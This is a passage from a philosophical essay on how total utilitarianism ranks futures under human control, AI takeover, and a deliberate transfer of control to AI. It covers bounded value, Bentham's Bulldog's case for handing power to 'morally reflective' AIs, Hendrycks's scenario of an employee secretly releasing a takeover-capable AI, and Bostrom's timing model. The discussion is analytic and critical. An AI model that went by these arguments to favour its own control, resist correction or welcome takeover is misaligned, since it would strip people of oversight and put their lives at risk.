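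*No Easy Eutopia* sounds more confident that the best uses far exceed the rest, but its conclusion requires a much weaker claim. If ordinary uses achieve a tenth of the value of the best, the conclusion stands, because most futures still fall well short. Dichotomy fails in that case, since a tenth is well above zero.

### Divided control

Even if valorium is a thousand times better than anything else, the future can still take any value in between. Suppose that one group controls a share r of the universe and fills it with valorium, while everyone else produces a thousandth as much per unit. The total is

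V = r + 0.001(1 − r)

which is about 0.1 when r is 10%, and 0.5 when r is 50%. If star systems are easy to defend, as MacAskill and Assadi think plausible, such a division could last indefinitely.

Small changes in the shares can then matter as much as large changes in risk. If the valorium group expects 30% of the universe, giving it 31% adds about 0.01 to the value of a surviving future. With an 80% chance of survival, that increase is worth as much as cutting the risk of extinction by 2.7 percentage points, but it counts for nothing under Maxipok.

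A forum reader thought that a very fine division would support Dichotomy instead. If thousands of groups settle different regions, their successes and failures average out, so most surviving futures end up with much the same total, which nobody can easily shift. Avoiding extinction before the division would then matter most. This argument requires the groups' choices to be independent, but if they share a culture, a legal system or an AI design, one early mistake could affect them all. The average might also be low. If every surviving future scores 0.1, there are still two clusters, but raising the average to 0.2 would do as much good as doubling the chance of survival.

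Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. Someone who gives equal credence to a two-cluster picture and a continuous one should still expect plenty of futures between the two clusters. They might reply that the stakes are higher if valorium exists, so they should act as though it does. *Beyond Existential Risk* answers that, by the same reasoning, a version in which the best use is a hundred thousand times better would deserve even more weight, and a version in which it is ten billion times better would deserve more still, with no obvious place to stop.

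### Did Bostrom claim this much?

In the forum discussion of the paper, one critic objected to the claim it tests. Bostrom called Maxipok at best a rule of thumb, and the critic argued that a rule of thumb can't be false and should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other simple rules. MacAskill and Assadi instead test the precise claim that, in the highest-stakes decisions, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. The critic had once broadly accepted Maxipok but wasn't sure they would ever have accepted that claim.

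The same critic proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy. Most potential lock-ins that would predictably move us away from the best outcomes may leave us with less than 10% of what we could otherwise have had. They would then count as existential catastrophes. A universe split evenly between a good civilisation and a bad one would be one exception, but the rule could still guide most decisions.

The paper says openly that it is making the rule precise, and the world-government example also counts against the loose version because it shows what the rule overlooks. The critic is right that a counterexample doesn't supply a better rule. The paper proposes working on *grand challenges*, events in which our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Applying this requires estimating long-run values that hardly anyone can estimate well. Another reader pointed out that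 rival governments might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values should shape it.

Under the weaker Dichotomy, however, an ordinary future under human control might itself be an existential catastrophe if surviving futures average 5 to 10% of the value of the best feasible one, as MacAskill thinks. Maxipok would then imply that we should avoid nearly every future we expect, but it wouldn't rank those futures.

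### If value has a ceiling

The remaining defence of two clusters is that value may have an upper limit. Most people would not give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, however good the better thing was. A *bounded* version of total utilitarianism respects this by passing the sum of welfare through a function that levels off:

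V = f(w₁ + w₂ + …)

Since f always rises with welfare, more welfare is still better, so bounded and ordinary totalists rank any two certain outcomes in the same order. They disagree about how much better one outcome is than another, and therefore about how to rank gambles.

To see how much changes, we can treat a common-sense utopia as the best use of one star and choose f so that one such utopia scores 0.8 out of a possible 1. We also assume that badness has no limit, because a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. The ceiling can apply either to the net total or only to the good, with the good and the bad added up separately.

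| Future | No ceiling | Ceiling on the net total | Ceiling on the good only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty AI civilisation, humans flourish around one star | 10⁻²² | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| AI civilisation worth 0.01 with no suffering, no human survivors | 0.01 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |
| Human control worth 0.1 with no suffering | 0.1 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |
| Perfect use of every star, except that 1% of minds are as miserable as the others are happy | 0.98 | Nearly 1 | About −10²⁰ |

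A ceiling on value affects disempowered survival most. A comfortable life under an AI that does nothing valuable with the stars is almost level with extinction if there is no ceiling, but most of the way to the best future if there is one. Suppose someone can either accept that life for certain or take a gamble with a 10% chance of human control and a 90% chance of total extinction. An ordinary totalist who values human control at 0.1 takes the gamble, which is worth 0.01 to her. A bounded totalist refuses because he values the gamble at about 0.1 and the comfortable life at 0.8.

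The view in the last column departs from totalism even when outcomes are certain, since it ranks an almost perfect universe far below an empty one. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more natural for a bounded view to add up good and bad separately, but this makes the view extremely sensitive to suffering. One part in 10²² of the universe is a whole star system, and that much misery is enough to spoil a universe of bliss. Netting the good against the bad first avoids this, but then a tiny change can raise a universe's value from the level of extinction to near-perfection. For example, if a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled some larger number of happy galaxies, adding a utopia around a single star would raise the total from 0 to 0.8.

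On either version, the worst feasible universe is about 10²² times as bad as the best one is good. MacAskill and Assadi point out that anyone who thinks the worst universe has more than a 1 in 10²² chance of occurring should expect humanity's survival to do more harm than good. Extinction therefore ranks above both human and AI control under the same ceiling that made good futures easy to reach.

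The effect of the ceiling also depends on what it applies to. If it limits the value of the whole universe, and distant aliens already have a great deal of welfare, humanity's contribution is so small by comparison that the value it adds is almost proportional to the welfare it adds. Bounded totalists then behave much like ordinary ones. They can avoid this by applying the ceiling to the difference humanity makes instead. But this can lead them to prefer one option even when another gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some.

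A totalist who isn't sure whether value has a ceiling could average a future's value across the competing views. Moorhouse and MacAskill split their credence equally between one unbounded view and two bounded ones. If all three views are scaled so that extinction is worth 0 and the best future 1, a common-sense utopia averages about 0.53. That scaling is arbitrary, though, and the methods Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible give the unbounded view more influence.

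### The distance between human and AI control

Without a ceiling, MacAskill's estimate puts ordinary human control at 0.05 to 0.1. At 0.1, human control is 0.9 below the best future, which scores 1, and at most 0.1 from an AI civilisation worth between 0 and 0.1. Human control is closer to AI takeover than to the best future unless the AI's civilisation scores below −0.8. A totalist can still care a great deal about a difference of 0.1, which is worth 10²¹ stars at their best use. But making human civilisation twice as good might gain more than making AI takeover impossible, since takeover may never happen.

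The gap may be smaller than that, depending partly on who would converge with whom. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe the three cases in the table, but the table's values are invented.

| After reflection | Human control | AI control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody agrees | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Humans agree with one another, AIs don't join them | 0.3 | 0.001 | About 0.3 |
| Many humans and AIs agree | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

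People who fear AI takeover often have the middle row in mind. Moorhouse and MacAskill think their arguments make that row less plausible, because shared human preferences seem too vague to guide everyone to the same tiny target. If something else does guide people there, such as the strength of the arguments or the nature of good experiences, it might guide AIs too. The middle row can still contribute the most to the expected gap. If it has a 10% chance and the other two rows have 45% each, it contributes 0.03, compared with 0.0225 from the bottom row.

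Ranking by degree also gives a totalist a reason to improve the futures that AIs control. The formula for EV_x can't show this, because it sets the value of every catastrophe to 0. Write C for the expected value of a catastrophe, and the gain becomes

(P_x − P_b)(K_b − C_b) + P_x(K_x − K_b) + (1 − P_x)(C_x − C_b)

Suppose that AI takeover is the only possible catastrophe and has a 20% chance of happening, and that the future is worth 0.1 under human control and 0.02 under AI control. A total utilitarian can then gain 0.0008 in expected value by cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point, by raising the value of human control by 0.001, or by raising the value of AI control by 0.004. Someone following Maxipok would pursue only the cut in risk.

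Building AIs that care about welfare for its own sake could make a future under AI control better, in case they ever stop obeying. MacAskill lists a similar idea among his promising areas of work, suggesting that advanced AI should have good, reflective values as well as accept correction. The two aims may conflict, because an AI with goals of its own has more reason to resist correction. If better values raised the worth of a future under AI control from 0.02 to 0.06, the totalist in this example would accept them even if they increased the risk of takeover from 20% to anything below 40%.

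## 2026: Deliberate transfer of control to AI and the case against totalist rankings

A totalist who would accept a higher risk of takeover to get AIs with better values may wonder why people shouldn't just give such AIs control. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues that they should, once the AIs have passed a long list of tests. Bentham's Bulldog is a pseudonym of the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who published the essay in June as a personal guest post in Forethought's newsletter.

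Like Davidson, he expects AIs to become kinder than people. He also expects them to become far more intelligent, and thinks a world with superintelligence will require some decisions faster than humans can make them.

AIs could instead enforce a tidied-up version of what people value today. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this would probably lose almost all possible value, because coming close to the best future requires right answers to several moral questions that philosophers still can't settle. One of his examples is the *critical-level* view, on which an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above some threshold. Suppose that the same resources could support a trillion lives with a welfare of 1 each, or a billion with 10 each, and that the threshold is 5. A totalist prefers the trillion, since their total is a hundred times as large. On the critical-level view, those trillion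 lives are worth

10¹² × (1 − 5) = −4 × 10¹²

so total extinction would be better. Whichever view is correct, fixing the other one for good would be a disaster. Like Moorhouse and MacAskill, he doubts that people would act on the right answer if they learned it.

Bentham's Bulldog wants the AIs to find the correct values and follow them, if there are any. Otherwise, he wants them to decide as a parliament would, with seats for each moral view according to how many people would hold it after careful reflection. He guesses that this compromise is worth less than 10% of the best future, and that the default, in which nobody aims at any moral view, is worth less than 10% of the compromise. Human control would then score below 0.01, well under MacAskill's 0.05 to 0.1.

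His figure for the compromise looks too low for a totalist. Totalists hold half the seats in his example, so if the parliament divided the galaxies in proportion to seats, their half would be worth 0.5, unless the other half contained enough misery to cancel it.

She also has to consider that the AIs may reject totalism. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they accept it, and that otherwise they choose the billion lives, which have 1% of the possible total. Handing over control is then worth about half the possible total, still far more than human control. But this assumes that the AIs are what they appear to be.

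### Giving control and losing it

Bentham's Bulldog requires that AIs behave well even when they have a real chance to misbehave, or that interpretability research reveal what they want. The AIs must also have stable preferences, be willing to change their minds for good reasons, and first do well at something smaller, such as running a company. Professional philosophers could judge whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans.

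A deliberate transfer of control to AI differs from an AI takeover because people choose it. It may still leave humans alive but disempowered, and a totalist would rank the two outcomes equally if the same AIs used the stars in the same way. But the AIs would probably differ, because a takeover is evidence that training failed, while people would have spent years testing the AIs they chose. Christiano's argument from cooperation between civilisations could favour handing control even to an unaligned AI, whereas Bentham's Bulldog wants alignment solved first.

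Giving up control and losing it may be hard to tell apart in practice. One route he favours is granting political rights to digital minds, which could soon outnumber humans and win every vote. A human who had voted against those rights might not consider the transfer voluntary, even though nobody had seized control.

He replies to the worry about disenfranchisement that keeping humans in charge would disenfranchise the digital minds, who may be nearly everyone who ever lives. He adds that humans could keep the solar system and whatever else they need, and let the AIs decide about the rest. He also finds it plausible that voting is valuable only because it leads to good decisions. A totalist has to accept that last point, at least when ranking outcomes, because a vote has no welfare of its own.

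One objection is that the AIs might reach moral conclusions that people find repellent. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human values will drift anyway over millions of years, and that the only way to prevent this is to lock values in, as we would hate the ancient Egyptians to have done with theirs. He adds that if you would want something after thinking more clearly, you already have a reason to want it. Dividing up space would again help, since most people care much more about what happens near Earth.

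Readers of the essay raised a problem that good values alone can't solve. Companies and governments can rewrite an AI's mind, so anyone who gained that ability after a transfer of control would control every institution at once. Bentham's Bulldog replied to one reader that AIs controlled by a corporation wouldn't be virtuous, but that reader was imagining a company that builds virtuous AIs, waits for people to hand over control, and then changes the AIs. The essay suggests requiring the leading AIs of several companies to agree, which would make this harder, but the reader doubted it would be hard enough.

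Another reader asked how an AI aligned with human values could endorse a morality that contradicts them. If the AI only does what people want, it may never act on its moral discoveries, but if it acts on them regardless, it looks misaligned. People could avoid the contradiction by asking for an AI that follows the best moral arguments, but they would have to still want that when the arguments went against them.

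Testing whether an AI is good at ethics is also hard when nobody knows the right answers. A LessWrong commenter suggested that even sincere reflection could lead AIs to conclude that they should pursue their goals selfishly and cooperate only with other powerful agents, which by then would not include humans. A totalist could accept this outcome if large numbers of selfish AIs led happy lives, but nothing in the argument makes that likely.

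Bentham's Bulldog discusses whether to hand control to AI but mostly leaves the timing open. Bostrom's argument about delay applies here. If a century of extra testing raises the chance of a good result by one percentage point, a totalist would expect it to gain roughly 100,000 times as much value as the delay loses. She could therefore accept Bentham's Bulldog's whole argument and still see no need to hurry, as long as waiting doesn't let someone worse take control or make a later transfer impossible.

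### The charge against utilitarians at AI companies

Three months later, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks cited the handoff essay as a warning sign in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026). He argues that utilitarians have far more influence at AI companies than among the public, and that their reasoning endangers humanity even if none of them wants anyone to die.

Hendrycks asks what they would do if they couldn't have both guaranteed human survival and a universe full of happy AIs. Suppose voters decide to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in charge of everything. A utilitarian employee who thinks this wastes the cosmos might secretly release an AI capable of taking over, accepting some risk that it kills everyone. Hendrycks calls this an insider threat, and suggests that once AI can do most AI research, the US government should block such employees' influence.

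His evidence that many insiders think this way is thin. Much of it concerns personal ties between company staff and effective altruism, a movement that includes many people who aren't strict utilitarians. He also cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with human extinction because AIs would be morally better, and another 5% because AIs would be fitter to survive. These figures are one person's impressions, but the logical point doesn't depend on them, because the totalist ranking can favour the release.

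In a discussion of the essay on the EA Forum, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, one commenter replied that a utilitarian has good reasons to want humans to survive and stay in control, because AIs may have no welfare, may suffer, or may not build a flourishing civilisation. Another pointed out that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue whatever strange goals it had, so even someone who wants AIs to inherit the universe has to solve alignment first. Both commenters dispute e(AI) rather than the principle. Their objections would no longer apply if the AI were very likely to create enormous happiness.

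Hendrycks prefers *Eigenism*, a theory in which each of us weights other beings' welfare by how closely they are connected to us. Happy AIs in a distant galaxy would count for very little, so human survival would rank near the top. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, objects that the theory divides a fixed amount of concern among copies of the same mind. If enough copies of someone are already suffering, creating 100 quadrillion more is hardly bad, which is alarming in a theory meant to guide the treatment of software. But rejecting Eigenism is not a reason to accept totalism, since most people give some priority to those close to them without following either theory.

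### Beings who gain more from resources

The philosopher Robert Nozick invented the *utility monster* in 1974 to embarrass utilitarians. It gains so much from everything it consumes that the theory seems to require feeding everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a paper that became a book chapter in 2021, argued that we may soon be able to build such beings. They call a being that gets superhuman amounts of wellbeing from resources a *super-beneficiary*. (A *super-patient* has higher moral status than a human, which is a more controversial idea.)

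Digital minds could have more well-being than humans in several ways. Software can run thousands of times faster than a brain, fitting thousands of years of experience into a calendar year. It doesn't need housing or suffer from ageing, and designers could remove the boredom that dulls human pleasures. If well-being consists of satisfied preferences, a digital mind could want something easy, such as for a certain red button to be pressed once. Digital minds could also be more numerous. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

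A commenter on the paper complained that it conflates super-beneficiaries with large numbers of minds, since a billion ordinary minds can outweigh humanity without any of them being a super-beneficiary. The distinction matters if you think one being's intense happiness counts differently from many beings' modest happiness, but not to a totalist, who adds up both in the same way.

Shulman and Bostrom write that if everyone followed "simple" utilitarianism, we would give all our resources to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once we were no longer useful. They don't recommend this. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. The third option is about 99.99% as good as possible for a totalist, and they think it may be more than 90% as good as possible from an ordinary human perspective,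 because digital minds would make the world so rich.

If either side might win everything, both should prefer the split. A totalist who expects a coin flip between her favourite outcome and one worth almost nothing values that gamble at about 0.5 and the split at 0.9999. Humans can also expect about half of what they want from the same gamble, compared with 90% from the split.

Hendrycks, writing in AI Frontiers, calls the human share a terrarium and says it still shows where utilitarian priorities lie. He is right about the priorities, since a totalist who could safely take the last 0.01% would take it. But "terrarium" understates the size of the share if the split covers the whole reachable universe, because 0.01% of that is about two million galaxies.

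Such a deal would be hard to keep, because the digital minds would vastly outnumber the humans and could vote away or seize the humans' share. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to honour the arrangement. This raises the question of whether it is acceptable to design someone's preferences to suit ourselves. They point out that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, so there may be no neutral default.

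### Killing people to make room

Critics often say that totalism could justify killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings. As with Shiller's proposal, the gain would be at most 10⁻²² of the possible value if humans would otherwise keep only the solar system. If a massacre had even a one in a billion chance of starting a war that ruined a future worth half the possible value, the expected loss would be 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or five trillion times the gain. Totalism itself therefore gives a reason not to try it. But a totalist would still rank a universe in which happier beings had painlessly replaced us very slightly above one in which we survived.

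This reply doesn't cover Hendrycks's case, in which sparing humans means giving up much more than one star. Suppose the voters' law would keep humans in control permanently, with a value of 0.1. Releasing the AI would kill everyone and be equally likely to produce a civilisation worth 0.5 or an empty one worth 0. The release has an expected value of 0.25, so it ranks above the law.

The best answer relies on the difference between ranking outcomes and choosing actions. Someone can accept the totalist ranking and also hold that nobody may kill people, or gamble with their lives without their consent, to bring about a better world. She would refuse to release the AI while agreeing that the outcome of releasing it ranks higher. A strict utilitarian can't give this answer, but she can say that a person who thinks they have found a good reason to kill everybody has almost certainly made a mistake,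 and that employees who might act on such reasoning give everyone else cause to stop them.

Moral uncertainty leads to a similar conclusion. Someone who is 60% confident in totalism could decide as a parliament would, with 60 seats for totalists and 40 for members who care mainly about people alive now. The totalists want the distant galaxies and the others want nobody killed, so an obvious bargain would satisfy both. This changes what she thinks is best all things considered, but the totalist ranking of the outcomes stays the same.

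A different method of handling moral uncertainty, which multiplies our credence in each view by what is at stake under it, may give nearly the opposite answer. If 10²⁰ times as much is at stake under totalism, it determines the choice even for someone who gives it a 1% chance of being true. Shulman and Bostrom mention that some methods would have us spend everything on super-beneficiaries even if we thought this was probably wrong. They find it more plausible that we should set something aside for existing humans, even if we thought the super-beneficiaries should probably get everything.

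### Tiny chances of enormous value

Philosophers call a theory *fanatical* if it lets a large enough prize outweigh any guaranteed good, however unlikely the prize is. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. Humanity can either flourish around one star for certain, which is worth 10⁻²², or switch on a machine that has one chance in 10²⁰ of producing the best feasible future and otherwise kills everyone. The machine's expected value is 10⁻²⁰, a hundred times as much, so a totalist who maximises expected value should switch it on.

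The ranking commits her to this only if she also multiplies values by probabilities, and she could adopt another rule. She might ignore chances below some level, such as one in a trillion, though any cut-off is arbitrary and people can split a large risk into many small ones that each fall below it. A ceiling on value would also lead her to refuse.

Even mild risk aversion is enough in this example. Economists often model it by raising the value of each outcome to a power below 1 before taking the average. With a power of 0.74, the best future still scores 1, so the machine scores 10⁻²⁰. The certain future scores

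(10⁻²²)⁰·⁷⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁷

which is about 5,000 times as much. As with a ceiling on the net total, the order of the certain outcomes stays the same, but the choice between the gambles reverses.

Risk aversion can have a less welcome effect on how totalists rank futures that might contain terrible suffering. A future with a 60% chance of being worth 0.5 and a 40% chance of being worth −0.5 has an expected value of 0.1, so it is better than extinction, which is worth 0. If losses count twice as much as gains, its score becomes 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, and a cautious totalist would prefer extinction.

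The objection applies well to Denkenberger's example, where a one in a billion chance of lasting human control was enough to justify a ten-year delay. It has less force in the main disputes about AI, where people argue over chances of 10% or 50%. Someone who refuses to act on such tiny chances can still think AI takeover would be a great loss, as long as she thinks human control has a reasonable chance of lasting.

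### Futures nobody can foresee

Assigning 0.2 to a civilisation of unbuilt machines over billions of years may seem absurd. Nobody in the Middle Ages could have estimated human welfare in the present century, even though they were human too.

A totalist can reply that she doesn't need a single number for each outcome. Suppose she sets extinction at 0 and thinks any value from 0.02 to 0.3 is reasonable for human control, and any value from −0.1 to 0.4 for AI control. Human control then ranks above extinction on every estimate she accepts. She can't rank AI control against either, because its range runs from below zero to above the highest value for human control. Her ranking is therefore partial, and she would lose its one firm comparison if she couldn't rule out a human future with more suffering than happiness.

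Some comparisons need no forecast. If the same AI would rule either way, human survival usually ranks slightly above human extinction, because the unknown welfare in distant galaxies is the same in both cases. Making an AI less likely to use suffering workers is an improvement whether its civilisation would otherwise be worth 0.3 or −0.3. In practice, these changes might also affect something else, such as how fast the AI expands, so a sceptic could still question the comparisons.

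Our ignorance of how much welfare each outcome contains doesn't change the outcomes' true ranking, but it does change how we should rank our choices. It favours choices that people can reverse and research that might narrow the ranges. Handing the problem to wiser AIs, as Bentham's Bulldog proposes, might also help, but we would still have to predict that they will stay wise.

Another response appeals to moral uncertainty. If totalism can't choose between two policies, someone who also gives weight to other views can let those views decide. The obvious candidate is a view that counts only people who already exist, since their next few decades are much easier to foresee.

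### If only people alive now count

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when such a view would favour launching superintelligence. He assumes that the average person now has 40 years left, and that superintelligent medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

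(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. He doesn't regard 97% as an acceptable risk, and goes on to add things that the simple model leaves out. If people discount future years by 3% a year, for example, the threshold drops to about 44%.

Here, x is the chance that everyone dies. Because a misaligned AI might let people live, Bostrom thinks the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher still, perhaps even 100%. By his figures, 1,400 years of life under AI rule would be worth more than our present 40 even if each year were worth only 3% as much as a year of life today.

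Leaving out future lives reverses much of the totalist ranking. The scores in the middle column are invented, except for the zero and the value of one star.

| Outcome | Total welfare, where the best future is 1 | Average years left for people alive now |
|---|---|---|
| Total extinction | 0 | 0 |
| AI kills everyone and builds a fairly happy civilisation | 0.2 | 0 |
| AI gives humans the new medicine but leaves the stars empty | About 10⁻²² | 1,400 |
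| Tyrant keeps the medicine to himself but uses the stars fairly well | 0.14 | 40 |
| Humans keep control, but the medicine comes too late | 0.1 | 40 |
| Humans keep control and get the medicine soon | 0.1 | 1,400 |

The scenario in which an AI kills everyone falls from first place to joint last. The scenario in which people survive comfortably under an AI rises from almost the bottom to joint first. It now ranks above a future in which humans stay free and settle the galaxies but everyone alive today dies after a normal lifespan.

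The best time to launch changes as well. In Bostrom's basic timing model, safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction each year, while people go on dying of other causes. Let m₀ be the present death rate (1/40 a year), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which the risk shrinks. When waiting is worthwhile, the formula for his best launch date implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

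(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the answer is 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes about nine years to fall to that level.

A totalist would wait longer, because deaths from old age hardly affect her total. How much longer depends on the other dangers humanity faces in the meantime. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would improve the odds only as much as a year of other dangers would worsen them. The table applies this rule to the same starting risk and rate of progress, and treats failure as worth nothing except in the third row.

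| What counts | Wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years of people alive now | 9 years | 19% |
| Total welfare, with a 0.1% yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe | 38 years | 0.9% |
| The same, if a misaligned AI would do half as well as an aligned one | 31 years | 1.9% |
| Total welfare over a billion years, with no other danger | About 170 years | One in 100 million |

A totalist who accepts Barnett's claim that an AI civilisation might be nearly as good as ours would therefore shorten her wait by less than one might expect. Even if the misaligned AI did 90% as well, she would wait about 16 years.

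Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, read Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls such a position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom himself advises moving quickly until superintelligence is possible and then pausing before fully deploying it, often for months or a few years, because safety researchers would learn the most once they had the real system to study. He also lists many ways a badly run pause could backfire, such as by pushing the work into secret military projects.

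Few people care only about those now alive. Many want their grandchildren to have children, or don't want humanity to end. Shulman and Bostrom note that a strict version of this view gives us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. They suggest that existing people's interests might instead get extra weight without deciding every question. In replies to readers, Bostrom described the view as one possible part of a more complex ethics rather than the position he would endorse overall.
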